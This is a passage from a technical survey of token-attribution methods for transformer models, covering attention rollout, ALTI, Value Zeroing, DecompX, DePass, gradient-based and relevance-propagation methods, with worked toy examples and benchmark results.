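Abnar and Zuidema tested only models with bidirectional attention, and they warned that both methods would favour early tokens in models that mask later ones. The first token in such a model can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there, and more accumulates with each layer.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a text-generating model reads "Jordan scored twice" and, at every position, each attention head gives equal weight to that position and all earlier ones. After 12 layers of standard rollout, the row for "twice" assigns 0.944 to "Jordan", 0.048 to "scored" and 0.008 to "twice" itself.

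Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved the general result for models without residual connections. As the number of layers grows, the product of the attention matrices puts all its weight on the first token, whatever the text. Restricting each position to a window of recent tokens only slows this down. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, extended the proof to models with residual connections. Any fixed weight on attention, including one half, eventually leads to the same collapse. Later tokens keep some weight only if the weights on attention shrink fast enough across layers for their sum to stay finite.

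Real models don't behave like this. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared rollout with input gradients for ten text-generating models from the BLOOM, MPT, Falcon, Qwen and SmolLM3 families. For each method, they averaged over many texts to get a profile of how much each position influences the next word. They then measured how far rollout's weight would have to move, as a fraction of the text's length, to match the gradient profile. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.62 without the residual connection and 0.60 with the connection given its standard weight of one half. With weights measured layer by layer, it was 0.09.

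So the residual weight accounts for most of the error in these averages, and leaving out the feed-forward blocks accounts for rather little. The comparison concerns only positions, though, so a method could get the average profile right and still pick the wrong word in a particular sentence. For the models that penalise distant tokens by a fixed formula, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the text's content from the attention weights and kept only the mask and the penalty.

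Abnar and Zuidema suggested normalising by the number of positions each token can see. Metzger and colleagues built such a correction into their version of flow, so that every token gets the same score when attention is equal everywhere. They still found that the first token contributed most in GPT-2 and DialoGPT, whatever the input. They attribute this in DialoGPT to its training on short Reddit posts, but it could also be because heads put unused attention on the first token, as described earlier. Changes from one predicted word to the next may be more informative than the totals. When GPT-2 continued "My name is John, my profession is" and reached "doctor", the flow shifted strongly towards "profession".

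### Later comparisons

Researchers now mostly include rollout as a baseline for newer methods, and it has not done well. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà tested it in 2022 on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the methods they compared in all six settings. One setting was again verb-number prediction, this time at a masked word. This is closer to per-token prediction than the original experiment was, so the result is more relevant here.

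In 2025, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared 14 methods on BERT classifiers for five datasets. They measured comprehensiveness without the normalisation, averaged over masking the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of tokens.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
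| Flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

Rollout beat raw attention only on IMDb and was the worst of all 14 methods on the other four datasets. Flow beat raw attention on every dataset except IMDb, but never matched integrated gradients, which takes about as long to run. These results are for predictions about whole texts, and masking up to 90% of a review produces some strange inputs. Even so, the original claim that rollout improves on raw attention doesn't hold in general.

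Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, sensibly treat rollout and other attention-based methods as revealing a model's internal routing, not as measuring how much a token influenced the prediction. For the label on "Jordan", rollout can suggest that evidence from "scored" may have arrived through "twice", but it can't show whether that evidence changed the label.

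## Weighting attention by the information it carries

Attention rollout treats each weight as the amount of information that passes between two positions. But a head multiplies the weight by a vector, and some vectors are much longer than others. If $f(x_j)$ is the hidden vector at position $j$ after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it, the head's output is

$$\text{head}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,f(x_j).$$

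A large weight on a short vector therefore changes the output very little. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring a position's contribution by the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert a_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$. The table applies this measure to the second-layer row for "Jordan" from the rollout example, treated as the row of a single head, with invented vector lengths.

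| Position | Attention weight | Vector length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| scored | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| twice | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The weights favour "twice" over "scored" by three to one, yet "scored" contributes more than twice as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. Length offset weight most for the separator token, SEP, where the two had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. Heads that put a lot of weight on SEP mostly multiplied it by a short vector, which fits the idea that attending to SEP is a way for a head to contribute almost nothing.

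Rarer words also tend to have longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its average vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. A heat map of lengths will therefore tend to highlight rare words in any text, whichever label the model predicted. The map often looks sensible anyway, because rare words carry more meaning.

### The rest of the attention block

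In their 2021 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues extended the calculation to the residual connection and the normalisation step. The residual connection is easy to include because it only adds another vector. Normalisation subtracts a vector's mean $m$, divides by its standard deviation $s$, and applies learned scaling weights $\gamma$ and a bias $\beta$. If the input $y$ is a sum of parts $y_j$, the output is also a sum:

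$$\text{LN}(y)=\sum_j \frac{y_j-m(y_j)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma+\beta .$$

This split is exact, but every part is divided by $s(y)$, which depends on all the parts. The formula gives each part's size in the sentence as it stands. Removing a part would also change $s(y)$, so the formula doesn't give the output the model would have produced without that part.

The residual connection matters far more than the vector lengths. In BERT-base, using lengths instead of weights lowers the estimated share from other positions only to 85.2%, while adding the residual connection lowers it to 22.3%, close to the final 18.8% given earlier.

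*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) adds the second normalisation step, which follows the feed-forward block, and then combines the layers with rollout. It measures each layer's residual weight instead of using the conventional one half. *GlobEnc* found that the two normalisation steps counteract each other, so including only one distorts the result. But it still leaves out what the feed-forward block computes and reduces every vector to its length.

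### Taking direction into account

Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and their lengths don't show this. Suppose the three weighted vectors in the toy example have two entries each: (0, 0.6) for "Jordan", (0.8, 0) for "scored" and (−0.3, 0) for "twice". Their lengths match the table. Their sum is (0.5, 0.6), because the vector for "twice" cancels part of the vector for "scored".

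*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* introduced a method called ALTI that scores each part by how close it is to the total. It also replaces ordinary length, which squares every entry, with the sum of absolute values. A few entries in transformer vectors are unusually large, and squaring lets them dominate. If $y_i$ is the block's output and $t_{ij}$ is the part from position $j$, the contribution is

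$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-t_{ij}\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-t_{ik}\rVert_1\right)} .$$

In the toy example, ignoring the residual connection, the output has a size of 1.1. Its distance from the vector for "Jordan" is 0.5, from "scored" 0.9 and from "twice" 1.4. Subtracting each distance from the output's size gives 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3. The negative value is set to zero, so the contributions are 75%, 25% and 0%. "Scored" contributes less than "Jordan" despite its longer vector because its first entry, 0.8, overshoots the output's first entry, 0.5. "Twice" contributes 0% because its vector points away from the output, although removing it would have changed the output. ALTI therefore measures how much a token's vector resembles the output, which can differ from how much the output depends on it.

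ALTI replaces the attention weights with these contributions and multiplies them across layers, as rollout does. In the test closest to per-token prediction, a fine-tuned BERT decided whether a masked verb in a Wikipedia sentence was singular or plural. The explanation was the masked position's row in the resulting matrix. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are measured here as plain drops in probability, so a lower sufficiency score is better.

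| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout of attention weights | 0.108 | 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.251 | 0.178 |
| Rollout of vector lengths | 0.273 | 0.152 |
| Gradient length | 0.284 | 0.145 |
| Integrated gradients (mean) | 0.317 | 0.174 |
| ALTI | 0.372 | 0.088 |

Replacing weights with lengths more than doubled comprehensiveness, and accounting for direction raised it again. A version of ALTI that measured distances with ordinary length scored 0.374, so the gain on this task came from direction, not from the handling of large entries. GlobEnc did slightly worse than the simpler length-based method. Adding the second normalisation step to ALTI made almost no difference on a sentiment dataset either.

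ALTI stops at the last hidden vector and doesn't use the output layer, so its scores for the masked verb would be the same for "singular" and "plural". Likewise, its scores for "Jordan" would be the same for "person" and "place".

### Silencing one position inside a layer

Another way to include the feed-forward block is to run it. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) introduced Value Zeroing, an ablation inside a single layer. To measure how much position $i$ draws on position $j$, it sets the value vector at $j$ to zero in every head, computes the rest of the layer as usual, and takes the cosine distance between the new output at $i$ and the original one. Queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't change. Removing the token would make the heads redistribute their attention, and the measurement would include the effect of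 that redistribution as well.

Value Zeroing also leaves the residual connection in place, so it measures only the information a token receives through attention. For "Jordan", it can compare the contributions of "scored" and "twice" but can't estimate how much of the label came from the name itself.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on five BLiMP datasets in which one cue word determines the grammatical form of a masked word. In "The pictures of Martha [mask] not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after. Across the layers, Value Zeroing assigned more importance to the cue than the other measures of mixing, while raw attention did worse than random scores.

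They also tested faithfulness by blanking out each token and correlating the resulting drop in probability with each method's scores. They used rollout to combine the layers for every method except DeepLIFT, which uses gradients.

| Rank correlation with blanking out tokens | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector lengths | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Vector lengths with residual connection and normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
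| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing had the highest correlation, but at 0.31 it was still weak, even on a test that favours ablation methods. More surprisingly, including the residual connection made the length-based scores worse. Mohebbi and colleagues argue that comparing the residual vector with the attention output is misleading, because after the first layer the residual vector already contains context from earlier layers. Rollout is supposed to account for that context, but it uses only one number per pair of positions.

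### Keeping each token's vector separate

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of the inaccuracy in earlier methods to rollout itself. Suppose "scored" changes the vector at "twice" in the first layer, but only in entries that the next layer's heads ignore. Rollout still passes the credit on to "Jordan", because it records only how much of "scored" is in the vector at "twice", not what that content is.

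DecompX avoids this by splitting every hidden vector into one vector per input token and carrying all of them through the model:

$$x_i=\sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}.$$

With the attention weights held fixed, a head transforms each part separately and the results add up. The normalisation steps split as before. DecompX divides each of the model's bias vectors among the parts by a rule based on the vector's dot product with each part.

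The feed-forward block is harder to decompose because its activation function is not linear. If a neuron's total input is $u$ and its output is $g(u)$, DecompX multiplies each part of the input by the same slope, $g(u)/u$, so the resulting parts add up to the neuron's actual output. Finally, DecompX passes the parts through the output layer to get each token's signed contribution to each logit. These contributions add up to the logit.

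Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT classifiers for sentiment (SST-2), inference (MNLI), hate speech (HateXplain), and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). The table gives the average fall in the predicted label's probability after masking the top tokens.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward blocks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
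| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX's lead over GlobEnc and ALTI is large, but much of it comes from including the output layer. Removing that layer from DecompX hurt its results more than removing the feed-forward blocks or the biases. The test measures the probability of one label, which puts GlobEnc and ALTI at a disadvantage because they explain how the model built a hidden vector. Keeping separate vectors also helped, since DecompX still beat GlobEnc without the output layer, the feed-forward blocks or the biases.

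DecompX should suit taggers well, since it has a separate set of parts at every position. To explain the label on "Jordan", a user would apply the output weights for "person" minus those for "place" to the parts at that position. But Modarressi and colleagues tested only whole-text classification, so DecompX's accuracy on entity labels is unknown. Memory can also be a problem, since a 512-token passage in BERT-base would need 512 vectors at each of 512 positions, or about 200 million numbers per layer.

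### Projecting contributions on the predicted word

The logit is a sum of the updates made in each layer, so we can use the output layer with less compute by projecting each head's contributions onto it directly. If the output direction for "person" minus "place" in the toy example is (1, 0), the contributions are 0 for "Jordan", 0.8 for "scored" and −0.3 for "twice", which add up to 0.5. ALTI gave "Jordan" 75% of the credit, but the contribution from "Jordan" has no effect on the choice between these two labels.

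Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, developed this idea for text-generating models. If $t^{\,l}_j$ is the part of layer $l$'s attention output that comes from position $j$, and $U_w$ is the output vector for word $w$, position $j$ adds $t^{\,l}_j\cdot U_w$ to the logit. Adding these amounts over the layers gives what they call the Logit explanation. It credits each position with everything in its vector, including content from other words. Their second method, ALTI-Logit, uses ALTI to pass that credit back to the input:

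$$\Delta_{w\leftarrow s}=\sum_l\sum_j \left(t^{\,l}_j\cdot U_w\right)M^{\,l-1}_{js},$$

where $M^{\,l-1}_{js}$ is the share of input token $s$ in the vector at position $j$ just before layer $l$. In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second. "Upon" therefore gets $10\cdot\tfrac12+4\cdot\tfrac14=6$.

They tested both methods on contrasts between a correct next word and an incorrect one, using Yin and Neubig's approach. The score is again mean reciprocal rank, where higher is better. The table gives some results for GPT-2 Small. Distance is the average number of tokens between the deciding word and the prediction.

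| What the next word depends on | Distance | Ablation | Gradient length | Logit | ALTI-Logit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This" or "these" before a noun | 1.0 | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.737 | 0.646 | 0.459 |
| Verb that needs an animate noun | 3.3 | 0.492 | 0.751 | 0.386 | 0.499 | 0.381 |
| Subject of a verb (BLiMP) | 3.9 | 0.557 | 0.617 | 0.802 | 0.949 | 0.488 |
| Subject of a verb (longest distance) | 16.4 | 0.371 | 0.433 | 0.454 | 0.566 | 0.249 |
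| Recipient named earlier | 14.9 | 0.865 | 0.860 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.245 |

Tracing credit back to the input helped most when the deciding word was some distance from the prediction. When the deciding word came immediately before the prediction, tracing moved credit away from it. ALTI-Logit beat ablation and both gradient methods on 12 of the 14 datasets with GPT-2 Small, but on only nine with the much larger GPT-2 XL, so its advantage is less general than the averages suggest.

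Machine translation allows a comparison with human judgement, since each translated word should depend on the source words it translates. Ferrando and colleagues measured the alignment error rate on German–English sentences in which people had marked the matching words. The rate was 48.6% for attention weights, 41.4% for vector lengths and 26.0% for projections on the translated word. A lower rate means closer agreement with the human markings, which makes the explanations more plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful to the model's computation.

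ALTI-Logit doesn't assign the feed-forward blocks' updates to any token. In their own analysis, Ferrando and colleagues found a single component in a GPT-2 feed-forward block that raises the logits of singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that". ALTI-Logit doesn't attribute this component's effect to "this" or "that", even though the effect depends on those words.

### Graphs and decompositions for generated text

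*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses contributions like ALTI's to build a graph for one prediction. The method starts at the position that makes the prediction and works down through the layers, keeping only the most important connections. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, compares it with path patching, which swaps parts of the model's computation between two nearly identical inputs. Information Flow Routes doesn't need such pairs, which is useful for ordinary text, but it tends to find larger and more generic sets of components. Because it measures contributions to hidden vectors, the study also used separate logit calculations.

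*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a method similar to DecompX to text-generating models. It runs the model once, freezes the attention weights and neuron activations, and then carries a separate vector for each input token to the output layer. It differs from DecompX mainly in how it divides the feed-forward block. When a Llama 2 model continued "The artist lives in Berlin, the capital of" with "Germany", DePass gave "capital" a score of 5.27 and "Berlin" 3.48. "Capital" probably supports the name of any country, so comparing "Germany" with "France" might have put "Berlin" first.

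Hong and colleagues tested DePass on factual completions like this one and on short texts that name two people and stop just before one of the names is repeated. For example, a text might mention Eleanor and Deanna and end as Eleanor wants to give a watermelon to someone, so the right next word is "Deanna". Masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the right answer much more than masking those ranked highest by gradient methods, raw attention or rollout. When only the top tokens were kept, the methods did about equally well, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead.

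In another experiment, they gave models a false statement along with a question. They trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful hidden vectors, used DePass to find the input tokens responsible, and masked those tokens. For one Llama 2 model, accuracy was 57.5% without the false statement, 10.2% with it, and 43.1% after masking. An earlier method that checks the hidden vector at each token's own position reached 25.7% with the same number of masked tokens. DePass did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This supports tracing content back to its source instead of crediting the position where it ends up.

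### Using only the embeddings and the output layer

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, skip the layers in between. They apply the output layer to the final vector at every position, take the logit of the predicted label, and multiply it by the length of that token's input embedding:

$$\text{score}_j=\lVert x_j^{0}\rVert_2\cdot \text{logit}_c\left(x_j^{L}\right),$$

where $x_j^0$ is the embedding, $x_j^L$ is the final vector and $c$ is the predicted label. The reasoning is that informative words tend to have longer embeddings, and that in a text classifier the important words end up with vectors similar to the one at CLS.

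NormXLogit is fast and does reasonably well. On BERT sentiment classifiers, masking its top tokens lowered the predicted probability by 0.423 on average, compared with 0.574 for DecompX and 0.367 for integrated gradients. On natural language inference, it came closer to DecompX, with 0.556 against 0.585. With Llama 2 on sentiment, it scored 0.341, while all three gradient methods did worse than random scores. It took about 0.36 seconds per text at any length, whereas DecompX took 0.39 seconds for 40 tokens and 2.36 for 512. But NormXLogit did worse than the gradient methods on sufficiency. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the words it selects matter in context but can't support the prediction alone.

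They also repeated the BLiMP test with masked words, using RoBERTa. NormXLogit gave the deciding words more credit than Value Zeroing, GlobEnc or ALTI in almost every layer. However, the best match came from the logit for the word "plural", which was not the word the model had to predict, so the method may be finding words that carry information about number, whether or not the model used them for this prediction.

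NormXLogit has a more basic problem with taggers. A tagger's output layer is trained to label each position separately, so the "person" logit at "scored" measures whether "scored" is a person's name. That logit will be low no matter how strongly "scored" supports the "person" label on "Jordan". The scores also don't depend on the target position, so two names with the same label in one sentence would get identical explanations.

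### Different explanations with the same total

DecompX and DePass both produce scores that add up exactly to the logit, but this doesn't mean they divide it correctly. Suppose a neuron receives 2 from "scored", −1 from "twice" and 0 from "Jordan", and outputs any positive total unchanged. Its output is 1. DecompX multiplies each part by the same slope, here 1, which gives 2, −1 and 0. DePass divides the output using a softmax over the three parts, which gives about 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. Both sets add up to 1 (apart from rounding), but "twice" gets a negative score from DecompX and a small positive one from DePass.

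The softmax also gives "Jordan" a share even though it contributes nothing. If the text had 100 such tokens, they would together get about 93% of this neuron's output. The slope, for its part, can miss a token that keeps the neuron from activating. If "twice" contributed −3, the total would be −1, the neuron would output zero, and both methods would give every token zero, even though removing "twice" would raise the output to 2.

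These choices matter more in deep models, because each layer divides up vectors that the layer below has already divided. BERT-base has 12 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48. An error in an early layer can therefore grow, even though the final scores still add up to the right total.

All these methods except NormXLogit, which doesn't use attention weights, treat the weights as fixed. They therefore trace the content that a head moved but don't explain why the head attended to one position instead of another. In the example of Eleanor and Deanna, the answer would be "Eleanor" if the text named Deanna again as the giver, so the repeated name decides which answer is correct. It can do this by changing which name the later heads attend to, without adding any content of its own to the answer. ALTI-Logit got a perfect score on sentences of this type because the test counts only the recipient's name as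 evidence. To find out whether the repeated name mattered, a user would have to replace it and run the model again.

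## Combining attention with gradients and relevance propagation

Attention weights alone don't show which label's score the shared content affected, or whether it raised or lowered that score. Projecting a head's output onto a label's output direction, as ALTI-Logit does, measures this effect, but only along the direct route from the head to the logit. A head in an early layer may also affect the score indirectly, by adding information to the vector at "Jordan" that a later layer turns into evidence for "person". The gradient of the target score covers both routes, because it measures how the score responds to a small change anywhere in the model.

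### Gradient times attention

Let $y$ be the target score, here the "person" logit minus the "place" logit at "Jordan". One backward pass gives the gradient of $y$ with respect to every attention weight in every head. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives a signed score for the link from position $i$ to position $j$:

$$g_{ij}=a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ij}} .$$

In the head from the previous section, the attention weights from "Jordan" to "Jordan", "scored" and "twice" were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If the gradients are 0, 4 and −0.5, multiplying each weight by its gradient gives scores of 0, 0.8 and −0.3. These equal the projections calculated earlier because this head's output goes directly to the output layer. In lower layers the two calculations differ, since the gradient includes the effects of all later layers.

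To explain a whole-text classifier, the user takes the gradient of a class logit and reads the attention row for CLS, the summary position. To explain a tagger's label on "Jordan", the user has to take the gradient of a score for "Jordan" and read the row for "Jordan". In the last layer, the gradient is zero in every other row because the label depends only on the final vector at "Jordan". In earlier layers, other rows can also affect the label.

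### Attention attribution

Gradient × attention has the same weakness as input gradients: a link gets no credit if the target score has already levelled off at the actual weight. Hao, Dong and colleagues addressed this in *Self-Attention Attribution* (2021) by applying integrated gradients to the attention weights of one layer at a time:

$$\text{Attr}(A)=A\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A}\,d\alpha .$$

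Here $A$ contains the layer's attention weights in all heads, $F$ is the target score as a function of those weights, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The user records $A$, multiplies it by several factors between 0 and 1, computes the gradient of $F$ at each scaled version, and multiplies the average gradient by $A$. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the target score with the recorded weights and the target score with those weights set to zero. The rows of the scaled-down versions don't sum to 1, so such weights never occur in normal use.

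The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that Hao and colleagues used the scores to remove heads from BERT, and that the important heads were highly correlated across datasets. This supports using the method to rank heads, which is a different task from ranking words.

To explain a tag, we set $F$ to the target score at "Jordan". The score on the link from "Jordan" to itself then measures only what passes from that position to itself through the attention heads. The residual connection still carries information past the layer when the attention weights are zero, so the method assigns no score to that information.

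### Tracing the weighted links through the layers

Both methods so far score links within a layer. In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf published two ways to combine such scores across layers, both based on attention rollout. The simpler one appears in Chefer, Gur and Wolf's *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. For each layer, it multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. It then updates a table of scores $R$, which starts as the identity matrix:

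$$\bar A=\text{mean}_h\left[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\right],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R .$$

The table applies this to the attention rows from the rollout example, treated as single heads, with invented gradients for "person" minus "place".

| Row | Attention weights | Gradients | Positive products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "Jordan" | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0.3, 0 |
| Layer 1, "scored" | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.7, 0 |
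| Layer 1, "twice" | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0, −0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Layer 2, "Jordan" | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0, 4, −0.5 | 0, 0.8, 0 |

After layer 1, the row of $R$ for "Jordan" is (1, 0.3, 0) and the row for "scored" is (0, 1.7, 0). Layer 2 adds 0.8 times the "scored" row to the "Jordan" row, which becomes (1, 1.66, 0), so "scored" gets all the credit among the context words. To see the evidence for "place", the user has to reverse the target score and repeat the calculation, which gives (1, 0.09, 0.40).

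The score of 1 for "Jordan" is the same in both directions because it comes from the identity matrix. This doesn't matter in a text classifier, where users discard the CLS score. In a tagger, it means the method can rank the context words but can't estimate how much the name itself contributed.

The size of the target score also affects the result. The gradient in layer 1 already includes the effect of layer 2, and the update then multiplies by layer 2's gradient again. Doubling the target score raises "scored" from 1.66 to 4.44 instead of 3.32, because contributions from routes through two layers grow fourfold. The ranking of words can therefore depend on whether the user explains a logit or a probability, even with only two labels.

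Chefer, Gur and Wolf's *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* presents the earlier and more complicated method. It replaces the attention weights in the product with relevance scores from a separate backward calculation, described below. The resulting table has a row for every token, but Chefer and colleagues use only the CLS row. If the table is computed for the label on "Jordan", its row for "twice" doesn't explain the label on "twice", because the gradients were all computed for the label on "Jordan". Their other paper shows the correct procedure for a model that finds several objects in a picture, which is to read row $j$ to explain object $j$.

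Most of the evidence for the earlier method comes from images. Chefer and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Their method scored 17.0, compared with 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for raw attention. Using only the last layer gave 18.0, so tracing through the layers added little. Their one text experiment measured agreement with words that people had marked in film reviews, which tests plausibility.

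### Weighting hidden vectors

Qiang, Pan and colleagues' *AttCAT* (2022) uses gradients of the hidden vectors instead of the attention weights. At each layer $l$, the method takes gradient × input for the vector at token $i$, weights it by the attention to that token, averages over the heads, and adds up the layers:

$$\text{AttCAT}_i=\sum_l \text{mean}_h\left[\alpha_i^{l}\left(\nabla h_i^{l}\odot h_i^{l}\right)\right].$$

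Summing the entries without setting negative values to zero gives each token one signed score. For a BERT classifier's "negative" label on "i do not like this movie", "not" scored 0.72 and "like" scored −0.37.

To explain the label on "Jordan", the gradients should come from the target score at "Jordan" and the attention weights from the "Jordan" row. The last layer then contributes nothing to the scores for "scored" or "twice", because the label doesn't depend on their final vectors. Middle layers can contribute to their scores, but by then their vectors mix information from several words, and AttCAT doesn't trace that information back to the input words.

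Qiang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring words from texts in 10% steps and averaged the fall in the predicted label's probability. The table shows their results for BERT. Higher values are better. CAT is AttCAT without the attention weights.

| Method | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | Yelp | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.138 | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Rollout | 0.286 | 0.139 | 0.151 | 0.277 | 0.331 |
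| Gradient × attention, all layers | 0.351 | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.439 | 0.310 |
| Chefer and colleagues' earlier method | 0.354 | 0.145 | 0.130 | 0.434 | 0.421 |
| CAT | 0.352 | 0.134 | 0.157 | 0.421 | 0.406 |
| AttCAT | 0.371 | 0.139 | 0.164 | 0.473 | 0.528 |

AttCAT leads clearly on IMDb's long reviews and slightly on SST-2 and MNLI. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, all the methods are within 0.011 of each other. Gradient × attention beats raw attention on four of the five datasets, but usually only by a little. For question answering, Qiang and colleagues counted how many of the answer's words were among the 20 with the highest scores. That doesn't test faithfulness, because a model may rely on words outside the answer to choose it.

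### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) follows the target score backwards and divides it among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the tokens. At a linear layer with outputs $z_k=\sum_j x_j w_{jk}$, each input gets a share proportional to what it added:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{x_j w_{jk}}{z_k+\varepsilon}\,R_k ,$$

where the small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Apart from $\varepsilon$, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP, which researchers had designed for image classifiers, to transformers. It used LRP only to compare heads and stopped before the input tokens.

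The starting point is easy to change. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) starts from a vector with a 1 at the target class or index and zeros everywhere else. For the toy tagger, the user would start from the "person" and "place" logits at "Jordan", giving them opposite signs, and set every other position to zero.

Attention is harder to handle because a head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the weights and the values. An earlier variant called CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed and sends all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides it between the two, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains. If $o_{ip}=\sum_j a_{ij}v_{jp}$ is entry $p$ of a head's mixture at position $i$, the rules are

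$$R(a_{ij})=\sum_p\frac{a_{ij}v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}}R(o_{ip}),\qquad R(v_{jp})=\sum_i\frac{a_{ij}v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}}R(o_{ip}).$$

By convention, each side of a product gets half the relevance, so the shares depend on how the calculation is grouped. If a model computes $abc$ as $(ab)c$, then $a$ gets a quarter of the relevance and $c$ gets half, but if it computes $a(bc)$, $a$ gets half.

The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax to the attention scores $s_j$, the scaled dot products of queries and keys. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives AttnLRP's rule by applying gradient × input to the softmax:

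$$R(s_j)=s_j\Big(R(a_j)-a_j\sum_m R(a_m)\Big).$$

In the first toy head, scores of 1.10, 1.79 and 0 for "Jordan", "scored" and "twice" gave weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Suppose the weight on "scored" has a relevance of 1 and the other two weights have none. The three scores then get relevances of −0.33, 0.72 and 0. The relevance for "Jordan" is negative because raising its score would lower the weight on "scored". Raising the score of "twice" would also lower that weight, but its relevance is zero because its score is zero. Adding 1 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged but change the relevances to −0.63, 1.12 and −0.10. The relevances add up to 0.39 in both cases instead of 1, so the softmax step also breaks conservation.

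Despite these oddities, the rule assigns credit to the queries and keys, which the vector decompositions in the previous section can't do. It can therefore credit words that affected the label by changing where a head attended. Another rule from AttnLRP divides that credit between the query at "Jordan" and the key at "scored".

### Carrying the output direction back to the input

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) uses the same softmax rule. DePass, covered in the previous section, carries a separate vector for each token forward through the model, while LTP carries one target vector backward, starting at the last position with the output vector of the answer token. At each layer, LTP finds the directions in the layer's input that would have moved the output towards the target, and adds them to the target vector at each position. When it reaches the embeddings,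 every position has its own target vector $t_i$, and a token's score is the dot product of $t_i$ with the token's embedding.

Within a head, half of the target follows the values, a quarter the query and a quarter the keys. The value route sends position $j$ the target vector from position $i$, multiplied by the head's matrices and by $a_{ij}$. The query and key routes depend on how a change in each attention score would affect the target:

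$$\delta_{ij}=a_{ij}\left(v_j-\bar v_i\right)W_O\cdot t_i,\qquad \bar v_i=\sum_k a_{ik}v_k .$$

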